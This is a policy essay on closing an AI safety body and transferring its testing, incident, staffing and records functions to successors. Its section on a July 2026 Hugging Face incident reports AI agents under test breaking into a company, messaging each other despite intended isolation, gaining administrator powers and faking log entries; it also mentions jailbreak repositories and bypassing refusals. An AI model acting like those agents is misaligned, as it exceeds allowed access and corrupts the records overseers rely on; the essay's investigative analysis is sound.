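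The partnership therefore closed on time, but part of its work had not yet been transferred. That may have been the best choice available, because Omicron was causing a sharp rise in cases that December. GAO warned that vaccine work could be interrupted but did not report any interruptions, and HHS rejected its recommendation on staffing. An outsider could not have told from the records whether HHS was ready, which is a problem for anyone planning a similar handover.

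GAO also criticised the partnership for leaving out the vaccine companies when it reviewed its own work. Representatives of two companies told GAO that they sometimes had to report the same information several times to different officials. Frontier developers will know of similar problems in an AI body, and the transition team should ask them before it copies the old procedures.

### Testing the successor

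Both organisations should agree on the pass mark for a readiness test before it begins. Someone outside both, such as a national auditor with technical advisers, should judge the result. The limits below are suggestions, since no AI body has yet gone through such a handover.

| Function | Test | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing before release | Repeat a past evaluation without seeing the old results | Score within the expected chance variation, in no more than the original time |
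| Model testing before release | Test a new model at the same time as the old team, without conferring | Finds every serious danger that the old team finds |
| Shared incident channel | Handle a simulated breach that begins at night or at a weekend | A person replies within one hour and warns the right agencies within four |
| Common test standards | Correct a flaw planted in an existing test | Agreed correction published within 60 days |
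| Emergency coordination | Call out the reserve without warning | Enough members present, with working access, within 24 hours |

The first test needs some statistics, because two competent teams will rarely get identical results. Suppose that the old team gave a model 200 attempts at a set of hacking tasks, and it succeeded in 60, or 30 per cent. The successor repeats the evaluation with 200 attempts. If *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of attempts each team makes, the standard error of the difference between their results is

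√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. If the teams really are equally good, their results should fall within 1.96 standard errors of each other, or about 9 points, 95 per cent of the time. The successor would therefore pass with anything from 21 to 39 per cent. A score of 15 per cent would suggest that it had set up the tasks wrongly or failed to get the best out of the model.

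With only 50 attempts each, the margin would be 18 points, and a weak team could pass. With 1,000 attempts each, it would be 4 points. Because the formula treats every attempt as independent, it somewhat overstates chance variation when both teams use the same tasks, so a strict judge could allow a smaller margin.

The teams must also use exactly the same version of the model. Because developers often withdraw old versions, the old team should choose at least one model whose weights are public and keep a copy. Even a perfect repeat shows only that the successor can follow the old team's method, so the successor should also test a new model independently.

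A few successful incident drills prove very little about a successor's reliability. If the successor answers all of *n* test alerts on time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95 per cent confidence. That is 45 per cent after five successes and about 5 per cent after 60. Running 60 full simulations is impractical, but sending 60 short test messages at random hours over a few months would cost almost nothing. One or two full simulations can then test whether the staff know what to do after they answer.

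The successor should take its first tests at least six months before the backstop date, so that it has time to fix problems and try again. If it still fails, closing the old body on time conflicts with keeping the work going. Founders can ease this conflict by writing a fallback into the closure rules. The body still closes on the backstop date, but named staff go to the successor on loan for a fixed period, much as defense personnel kept working on vaccine supply. This keeps the function running without reopening whether the old body should exist.

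### Keeping a function in reserve

Some functions are needed rarely but urgently, such as finding computing time for researchers in a pandemic. In March 2020, the White House, IBM and the Department of Energy announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined universities and national laboratories in donating time on powerful computers to researchers studying the virus. The consortium grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects. Its reviewers could match a proposal to a suitable machine within days, far faster than supercomputer time is usually allocated.

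In October 2021 a White House science and technology subcommittee published a blueprint for a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. The government would make agreements with computer owners and experts in advance so that it could mobilise them in the next emergency. The reserve does not appear to have opened. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot programme that shares computing power with AI researchers, but it was designed for ordinary research rather than emergencies.

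The members had volunteered during a pandemic, when the need was obvious, but a reserve has to persuade them to keep making promises between emergencies. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet has done this since the early 1950s by giving American airlines preference for the military's peacetime business in return for promising aircraft for emergencies. The government has called on the fleet three times, most recently during the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021.

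A reserve for AI emergencies could similarly give developers, cloud companies and testing groups preference for certain government contracts. In return, they would name people who could be released at short notice, agree on confidentiality terms and promise computing time. A small office would have to keep the contact list current and run a drill at least once a year, since people change jobs and access accounts expire.

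The rules should also specify who can activate the reserve and for how long. Without a limit on each activation, an official could revive the closed emergency body indefinitely by calling it a reserve. Thirty days would be a reasonable limit, with one extension if the incident is ongoing.

### Choosing a home for each AI function

The main candidates to take over an AI safety body's work are government institutes, independent evaluators and industry forums. Each is suited to different work, so handing everything to one successor would probably be a mistake.

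| Function | Recommended home | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for weapons and serious hacking dangers before release | Government institute | Ministers reorganise it or change its priorities |
| Other testing before release | Independent evaluator | It depends on developers for access or fees |
| Shared incident channel | Government institute or cyber agency | Companies hold back reports that could lead to penalties |
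| Common test standards | Industry forum to draft, government institute to approve | The largest companies write rules that suit them |
| Emergency coordination | Dormant reserve under a named official | Its contacts and skills go out of date |

Government institutes can use secret information about weapons, and developers may trust them with unreleased models more than they would a private company. Independent evaluators are better placed to publish findings that embarrass a government or a company it favours. But evaluators paid by developers have a reason to keep them happy, and those that take no fees still need a developer's permission to access its models. A partial remedy is to fund evaluators from a levy on all frontier developers and have a public body decide which models each evaluator tests.

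An industry forum should not take over pre-release testing, because its members would be judging their own products and those of their rivals. It can help write standards, since developers know which tests still work on new models and can agree on technical details faster than a government committee. The government institute should consult smaller companies before making the final decision on those standards. If it approves the forum's proposals without reviewing them, it will make private rules look official without improving them.

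The incident channel is the hardest function to hand to a successor. A government office can warn the police, other countries and companies outside the forum, but developers may be slow to report mistakes to an organisation that can fine them. American aviation separates the two roles. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned, and people who report promptly get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations.

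An AI channel could use a similar division for near misses, with reports going to an institute that has no enforcement powers. This would work less well for serious breaches. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name would often fail to hide its identity, and an attack in progress may require action against a named system within hours. Reports of serious breaches should go straight to an authority that can act. Exchanging warnings through the Frontier Model Forum would not be enough, because a member might leave and the next target might be a company outside the forum.

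Another risk of handing emergency coordination to a forum is that its members may disagree about whose product caused the emergency. A government official should have the power to activate the reserve and call the meeting, even if company engineers do most of the work.

### When the host department disappears

A function placed in government can still be moved, as happened with Britain's AI Security Institute. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and one of his first acts was to break up the institute's host, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that AI policy and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Cyber policy and government digital services went to the culture department, and science went to an enlarged business department.

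The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* announced the institute's move in a sentence that also covered AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. The prime minister created a separate AI Taskforce at the centre of government. *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Lord Vallance, until then a minister in the abolished department, as its chair. On 23 September, about two months after the reorganisation, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the taskforce's security adviser, which gave the two bodies a direct link.

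This was in some ways an easy handover, because the institute kept its name and function and moved closer to the prime minister. Its letter on the dangers of AI, which Burnham read to MPs in November, suggests that it hasn't lost influence. But in October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Moving towards the centre of government may make that harder if ministers want the institute to support their plans for economic growth.

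The reorganisation also cost money. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront, with lost productivity costing far more. That figure is for a whole department, and the AI institute's share is unknown. Ian Hogarth, the AI institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. It is too early to tell how many left the AI institute for this reason. The Institute for Government called the break-up a mistake and urged Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities from the departments that inherited the work.

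Coordination with cyber officials is a particular concern. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that the split raised a question for the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which depend on working closely together. The centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, did not move, so its technical staff can still call the same people at the institute. The greater danger is that the policy teams above them, now in different departments, will give conflicting instructions or each assume the other is handling a problem.

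Small details can also become outdated after a transfer. In mid-October, the search-engine description on the AI Security Institute's website still called the institute a directorate of the abolished department. This did no obvious harm, but the same mistake in an emergency contact list could send a warning to an inbox nobody checks. A change of host therefore calls for a short version of the full procedure, even if no staff move. Within the first week, the new department should confirm the institute's budget and legal authority, check every agreement that names the old department, and send a test alert through the incident channel.

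## Keeping the expertise when staff leave

A successor can receive an emergency body's software, contracts and contact lists and still be unable to do the body's work. Written methods, such as test procedures and scoring rules, should survive if somebody keeps them and the new team reads them. Unwritten skill is harder to keep. An experienced tester can often tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the testers set the task up badly, but may struggle to explain how. The government also loses working relationships with companies when a team disperses. Company engineers will answer an evaluator's call sooner if they know the evaluator and trust them with secrets.

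The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how testers at Britain's AISI used an algorithm to send one chatbot thousands of automated questions and get past its refusals. A successor could copy the algorithm but would find it harder to replicate the testers' sense of what to try when the next model refuses to answer. Trust also matters, because the testers tell companies about the flaws they find, and the companies try to fix them and report back. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

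Unwritten skill is usually called tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, define it as knowledge embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. They argue from the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections that it is crucial to designing a bomb. If design work stopped and the designers had nobody to teach, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A country could build them again, but it would partly be reinventing them rather than copying.

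Even the first bomb's designers underestimated this kind of skill. In an article for The Independent, the two researchers wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. British scientists worked there during the war, yet after Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, it took more than five years to test one. Britain also had to produce the plutonium, so the delay can't be attributed to missing skill alone.

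Weapons design is an extreme case because few people do it and they work in secret. Plenty of people outside government can test AI models, so the skill is unlikely to disappear. The more realistic danger is that a government loses it while the companies it is supposed to check keep it.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, an American submarine-launched warhead. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and closed the production facilities in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to extend the warhead's life and needed to make the material again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

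NNSA recognised the problem at the start and made a sensible plan to open a new plant early enough to relearn the process, practise meanwhile in a small pilot plant, and develop an alternative material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency stopped funding the pilot work for a time. It also dropped the alternative material because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. NNSA had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that this assumption was often wrong.

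In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on the alternative material, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

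The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, argued that GAO's report showed terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. It has a point, since the delay in opening the plant matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. But NNSA needed those two years of practice because it had lost the knowledge. Better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos later reported that the original process had depended on a detail whose importance its operators had never recognised.

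NNSA eventually recovered the skill. NNSA said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old, in answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published. An agency with years to spare can relearn a lost process, but an AI testing team may have only weeks before a developer releases a model.

### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce is a closer comparison for a joint AI body, because it brought people from industry into government to deal with companies during an emergency. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it from May 2020 until December, when Britain became the first country to roll out a COVID-19 vaccine. On 1 October 2022 the taskforce moved into the UK Health Security Agency, a permanent public body.

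Two months later, Bingham told MPs that the government was dismantling what her team had built. The National's *Dame Kate Bingham condemns Britain's loss of Covid innovation* (2022) reports her view that Britain was only "marginally better" prepared for a new pandemic. Her main complaint, according to the UK Parliament transcript, was about leadership. When she left, she had recommended an independent chair with industrial experience to bring the work together, but the government had not appointed one. She said of a national vaccine manufacturing centre, which had since been sold, that Britain had not necessarily lost the people and skills, but "there is no leadership and there is no mandate". She did not know who a company with a new vaccine would now talk to.

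Bingham also described trouble with a National Health Service registry of volunteers for vaccine trials, which was in effect a reserve list. About 550,000 people had joined, and then learned by email that it was closing. A minister reversed the decision, but she thought a lot of goodwill had already been lost.

Jenny Harries, the agency's chief executive, replied at the same hearing that work with industry was continuing and that Bingham might "not be seeing everything that is happening". A new vaccine evaluation centre would give companies a single point of contact. Thomas Waite, the deputy chief medical officer, pointed out that Britain had given an updated vaccine to 4.6 million people by early October, when France was just starting to use a later version. This was a success, but officials had bought the vaccine and planned its rollout in the spring and summer, before the taskforce moved,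 so it is weak evidence that the move preserved the taskforce's abilities.

MPs also asked why the government still hadn't signed a deal with Moderna to develop and make vaccines in Britain, more than five months after agreeing its outline. Neil O'Brien, a health minister, answered that a long, open-ended agreement took time to negotiate and that nobody had mishandled it. The government signed the deal that December, and Moderna opened its British plant in 2025, which supports his account.

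Later evidence reflected worse on the government. In January 2024 Clive Dix, who had succeeded Bingham as chair, told MPs that there had been "a complete demise" of the work to prepare for the next pandemic (Sample, 2024, *UK less prepared for pandemic than pre-Covid, former vaccine chief warns*). Dix and Bingham were both defending something they had built, so their judgement deserves somewhat less weight. But The BMJ reports that a month later Harries told the same committee that she had not previously seen the taskforce's recommendations, although her agency had by then housed the taskforce for nearly 17 months.

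Written advice ought to be the easiest kind of expertise to hand over. An AI safety body's wind-down provisions should require the head of each successor organization to confirm in writing that they have received the body's final recommendations, and to publish a reply within a fixed period, such as 90 days.

### Staffing at the AI institutes

Turnover at the American testing centre, CAISI, has been most visible at the top. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 Collin Burns became director and lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, although an official cited in Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, described the appointment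 as interim from the start. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

The administration has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), other staff have also left and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the closer connection could bring it more money. The immediate effect of the move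 on the centre's capacity is the loss of three experienced people.

AISI is in a much stronger position. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But it caps pay at £145,000 a year (about $195,000) for everyone below the senior leaders. The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". A $2 million package would be about ten times that cap.

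People also move from developers into government. AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Mint notes, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined. Governments would struggle without such people. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If a past job at a developer disqualifies someone, as apparently happened to Burns, the government has few qualified people left to recruit.

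These cases show that the institutes compete for staff at a disadvantage even when no closure is expected. We cannot tell from them how many ordinary testers leave each year, or how many more would leave once a closing date was public.

### After the announcement

After a body announces its closure, the staff with the best job offers tend to leave first. On an evaluation team, these are likely to be the people who have tested the newest models. The team's head count can therefore still look adequate after it has lost the two or three people who could run its hardest tests.

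Staff on loan have jobs to return to, but they may take confidential information with them. OSRD's volunteers mostly went back to universities, but an engineer on loan from a frontier developer returns to a company the body has evaluated. That engineer may know the secret test questions and the weaknesses of a rival's unreleased model.

Staff who stay until the body closes may be applying for jobs at the companies they are testing. Even without a bribe, a tester who hopes to work for a developer may describe a worrying result as inconclusive, and outsiders will struggle to tell a softened finding from an honest judgement.

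### Comparing the remedies

The table gives the cost of seven remedies for an imaginary body of 100 people. The costs are based on a salary of £145,000 for everyone, so most of the salary figures are probably too high, though they leave out pensions and employers' taxes.

| Remedy | Illustrative cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retention pay of three months' salary, due on completion | £3.6 million | Too small to hold people whom developers want |
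| Guaranteed return posts | Falls on the home employer, which must keep the job open | Staff know whom they will work for next |
| Six-month paid cooling-off period for 20 people | £1.5 million | Discourages people from joining |
| Limits on reusing confidential knowledge | Mainly legal advice and enforcement | Breaches are hard to detect |
| Three months of paired work with 20 successor staff | £0.7 million | The successor must already have staff |
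| Recorded evaluations, taking 5 per cent of 50 testers' time | £0.4 million a year | Recordings contain dangerous material and go out of date |
| Reserve list of 40 people, with five days of exercises a year | £0.1 million a year, plus an organiser | Members may work for the company at the centre of the emergency |

The remedies that have been priced would together cost about £6.3 million in the final year, a little under a tenth of AISI's annual spending. Cost is therefore not a good reason to neglect them, but some will work much better than others.

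Retention pay is the most obvious remedy and probably the most overrated. Each person in the example would get £36,250, which someone on a $2 million annual package earns in about nine days. It is more likely to keep administrators, civil servants and academics, whom a wind-down also needs. Payment should depend on someone outside the body accepting the finished work, so that staff can't collect it just for staying until the end. Developers could also help by letting people they recruit from the body start later. Each developer should promise this separately to the government, because an agreement among competitors not to hire certain people could break competition law.

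A guaranteed job to return to removes the need to look for work during the wind-down, as the right to FDIC jobs did for the Resolution Trust Corporation's permanent staff. It also suits university researchers, whom American agencies can borrow for up to four years under a federal exchange scheme that excludes companies. For people on loan from a developer, however, the guarantee strengthens the conflict of interest. They should build shared testing tools instead of judging any company's models, because even a harsh finding about a rival could benefit their employer.

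A cooling-off period deals with that conflict more directly by making staff wait before they join a company they have evaluated. Existing American law is weaker. It generally lets former officials take the job, but restricts them from representing a company to the government on matters they handled, and bars senior ones from lobbying their old department for a year. If the old office has closed, any ban on contacting it should also cover its successor.

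A six-month wait before taking a new job is reasonable, since knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses goes out of date quickly. But someone with an offer of $2 million a year would give up $1 million and receive about $97,500 in government salary instead. The rule should therefore cover only people with the most sensitive knowledge, and they should know about it before they join. It should also be set by statute, because California, where most American frontier developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job.

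Confidentiality rules have to continue after any waiting period ends. AISI's staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. A closing body's agreements should list what remains secret, such as unpublished test questions and flaws that a developer has not yet fixed. They should leave former staff free to use general methods and to report a serious danger to a named authority. The successor needs the right to enforce the agreements, because otherwise nobody could do so after the old body closes.

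Paired work transfers skills, which none of these rules does. It should begin before the closure announcement if possible, because the best teachers may be the first to leave. Recordings are a useful supplement if testers explain their choices aloud, including the approaches they abandoned. The Fogbank case suggests that even a careful recording will miss things the experts don't know they are doing. The successor should therefore repeat a recorded evaluation while the original testers are still available to answer questions.

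A reserve list is the cheapest way to keep access to people after the body closes. The yearly exercise should use a recent model, because testing an old one would show little more than whether people can be reached. The list should include people from several employers, and more of them than an emergency would need, so that the organiser can leave out anyone whose company is involved.

### When dispersal helps

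Former staff can also use their expertise elsewhere. After the wartime Radiation Laboratory closed, its former staff and a 28-volume series of technical books brought its methods to universities and industry. Bingham told MPs that the government had apparently modelled new programmes for cancer, dementia and other conditions on the Vaccine Taskforce, and that she was advising those programmes.

A former government tester who joins a frontier developer could improve its internal tests, which can find flaws long before outsiders see the model. One who joins a university could train students. These benefits are a good reason not to make restrictions on departing staff too broad. However, a tester who joins a developer also knows how to help its models pass outside tests without making them safer.

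If nearly all the departing staff join two or three developers, those companies will test their models better, but the public will be less able to check the results. The closing body could encourage a wider spread by funding posts at universities and independent testing groups. Ten two-year fellowships at £145,000 a year would cost £2.9 million, less than the retention pay in the example. The fellowships should start only after the successor has passed its readiness tests, because until then the successor needs the same people.

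## Disposing of model access, test sets and incident records

If no one takes charge of a closing body's model access accounts, test questions and incident records, they may stay on old servers, pass to an office that the developers never agreed to deal with, or disappear when a computing contract lapses. The body can return each item to its owner, destroy it, transfer it to a successor, publish it, or place it in escrow with a neutral party that releases it only on agreed conditions.

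The table lists a suggested default for each class. Some checks use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, so an outsider can confirm that a file is unaltered without having kept a copy.

| Holding | Default | Who must consent | How to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | End it; the successor gets new accounts | Developer, for the new accounts | Staff try the old accounts and fail |
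| Copies of model weights | Return or destroy; escrow if an incident is open | Developer and any investigating authority | An auditor checks each copy against a log |
| Unreleased test questions | Transfer; publish a harmless sample | The body and any outside authors | Fingerprints match |
| Evaluation results | Transfer in full; publish a summary | Developer, for its trade secrets | Successor recalculates a headline figure from the raw data |
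| Incident reports and logs | Transfer to a restricted archive | Whoever supplied them voluntarily | Successor retrieves a sample of files |
| Security-sensitive findings | Warn whoever can fix the flaw, then transfer | The office that classified them, if they are secret | Recipient acknowledges in writing |
| Software and computing contracts | Transfer or end; publish harmless tools | Supplier | Final bill, and proof that the supplier wiped the storage |

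Model access is the most urgent item. Developers often give American government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, and a forgotten account could let a former employee or a thief use one. Weights are harder to account for, because backups and test machines may hold extra copies. One way to destroy them is to encrypt every copy from the start and later delete the key. But nobody can prove that an unrecorded copy doesn't exist, so the body should log each new copy immediately.

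### What existing agreements provide

Very little is public about what happens to this material. In May 2026 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part, so other agencies may hold results too. The announcement gives no end date and no rule for returning, keeping or destroying what the developers supply. The government does not appear to have published the agreements.

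On 11 May Rozen reported for Reuters that the link to the announcement had stopped working, and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* found no public explanation. A closing body should archive its web pages as well as its secret files.

Britain has published more. A minister told Parliament that its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are on the government's website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, AISI is to get "priority technical access" to frontier models. The memorandum is not legally binding, according to Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI*, and it runs for 36 months, according to Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind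 to boost AI innovation*. That would take it to December 2028, but the science department, which was the government's party to it, no longer exists.

The memoranda are general, and the working terms for testing a particular model are secret. In March 2026 a minister refused to say which models the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could use, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). AISI has acknowledged receiving non-public tools and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI. This material would help anyone trying to defeat those safeguards.

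The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have since exchanged "jailbreak repositories", collections of ways to get past a model's safeguards. The agreement's text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that leaves must delete what it received from its rivals, or who would get the shared files if the Forum closed.

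### When developers did not choose the successor

A developer that trusts a standards agency with its model may not trust a White House office or a regulator that can fine it. Two precedents suggest that governments can handle this by asking the developer. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share model access (UK AI Security Institute, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). Britain then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed the results to the Americans under that agreement. Anthropic described the transfer in its launch post, which MeriTalk quotes, so it evidently had no objection. The US centre also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers after the Commerce Department changed the centre's instructions.

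Asking a developer to consent to a transfer works less well at closure, because a developer whose model did badly has the strongest reason to refuse. This is another reason to name the successor in the original agreement, which should also give the developer perhaps 60 days to object. An objection could stop the transfer of the company's model and trade secrets, but it should not stop the transfer of the body's own findings, or a company could use the closure to hide a bad result.

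### What US records law requires

Under the Federal Records Act, a federal agency may destroy a record only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. Information that an agency makes or receives in its public business is generally a record if it is worth keeping as evidence of the agency's work or for its content, so an agency can't promise to destroy everything. New schedules go out for public comment before approval, and a body that waits until its last month will probably run out of time. It is unclear whether a borrowed copy of a model's weights counts as a record, so the body should ask the Archives before the first model arrives and before it promises a developer that it will delete anything.

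Moving records to another agency generally requires the Archivist's written approval, unless the agencies belong to the same department or a law or executive order directs the move. Restrictions on their use continue after the transfer. But if an agency closes and no successor takes over its function, the Archivist may relax restrictions that the agency placed on records now in the Archives. A developer that wants its information kept secret therefore has a reason to want a named successor.

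The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, even after the agency closes. Requests then go to whoever holds the files, and officials must not destroy a record while a request for it is pending. Exemptions cover classified information and companies' confidential commercial information. A separate rule covers cooperative research and development agreements, which federal laboratories use for joint work with outsiders. It protects the partner's own secrets and lets the laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. Results produced under such an agreement in 2026 could lose that protection in 2031, after the body had closed, though another exemption might still apply.

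The act did not cover the 9/11 Commission, which was part of the legislative branch. The commission asked that the Archives open its papers in January 2009. The act also excludes White House staff whose only job is to advise the president. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public generally can't request their papers until five years after the president leaves office. If the Super Intelligence Force falls into this group, requests for its files could not begin until January 2034. Its plan to run a reporting system for laboratories makes it look more like an ordinary agency, but founders shouldn't leave that question to a court.

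An industry-run body usually has none of these duties. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private researchers' data were not agency records, even though the government had paid for the study and had a right to obtain the data. The Frontier Model Forum could therefore delete its archive when it closed, unless a contract, lawsuit or investigation required it to keep the files.

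Anything a company gives the government may become an agency record, but some exchanges produce few records. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes voluntary briefings, which may be informal, in which a developer tells officials about a new capability or early findings from its internal tests. An official's notes might be the only public record of such a briefing. A government that relies on an industry body should require it by contract to log these briefings and to deposit its incident files with a public archive when it closes.

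### The Hugging Face records

The investigation of a July 2026 incident shows which files a later investigator would need. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

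The investigators had two main collections. The first contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, which the investigators pieced together from 1.2 million database entries. The second contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators relied heavily on tracing messages back to the agents that had written and read them, so each collection would have been much less useful without the other.

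OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, chosen to include every agent that had used the main message board. Working from the smaller set, METR mistook a leading agent's name for that of a project phase, and it didn't discover the error until its third visit. A closing body should therefore keep complete sets of logs, because staff can't know which parts a later investigator will need.

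The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, and at least 96 contained entries that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator powers over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but could not rule it out. An incident team should copy logs to separate storage as soon as it can, and record the time of copying and the logs' cryptographic fingerprints. The successor needs those notes too, because records can be hard to identify later without them. The National Archives, for example, still lists 89 glass negatives from OSRD's rocket division as "unidentified".

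METR could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would do in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to test this and to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs. Investigators would need the model, its training records and the exact test settings. If a body closes during such an investigation, its successor must be able to make the developer keep all of these.

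Nobody could read more than a thousand very long transcripts by hand, so the archive also needs secure computers on which investigators can run AI tools. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material, and its AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The agents also made errors that METR did not catch for some time, so the archive should keep the original logs as well as any AI-written summaries.

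OpenAI could redact anything in METR's report that wasn't already public, and it limited the report to thirty direct extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Still, a public body that kept only the published report would have a small part of the evidence.

### Keeping evidence without keeping every secret

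Developers have good reasons to want their material destroyed. Stolen weights could let someone use a model without its safeguards, and incident logs may contain passwords and working attack methods. But if the body destroys its test results and the developer deletes the model, nobody can check the developer's later claim that government testers found the model safe.

For most models, the best compromise is for the developer to keep the weights for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while the successor keeps the test results and the model's fingerprint. This avoids creating another copy that thieves could target. In a dispute, the successor can use the fingerprint to check whether the developer has handed over the model that was tested. The arrangement depends on the developer keeping the file, and a body that tested the model only through an online connection would have to trust the fingerprint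 the developer supplied.

Escrow is worth the extra risk when a model has caused serious harm or the developer might go out of business. The custodian could hold an encrypted copy and divide the key among the developer, the successor and an independent auditor, so that any two could open it. This would prevent the developer from blocking an investigation alone and the government from opening the copy alone. The agreement should list the reasons for opening the copy, such as a court order or a serious incident involving the same model, and set a date for destroying it.

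A body can also avoid holding some secrets. In March 2026 the US centre signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data without handing it over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into testing systems while the model, the data or the questions stay confidential. Testing this way would leave the body with less to dispose of at closure, but also with less evidence of its own, so it should still keep the results and a record of exactly which model it tested.

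### Custody of test questions

Publishing test questions helps other researchers find mistakes and build better tests. It also lets developers train on the answers, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the web. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the test.

Publishing a random half of the questions gets some of both benefits. Suppose the body has 200 questions of mixed difficulty, publishes 100 and gives the rest to its successor. A later model answers 70 per cent of the published questions correctly and 50 per cent of the secret ones. With an average success rate of 60 per cent, the standard error of the difference is

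√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.069,

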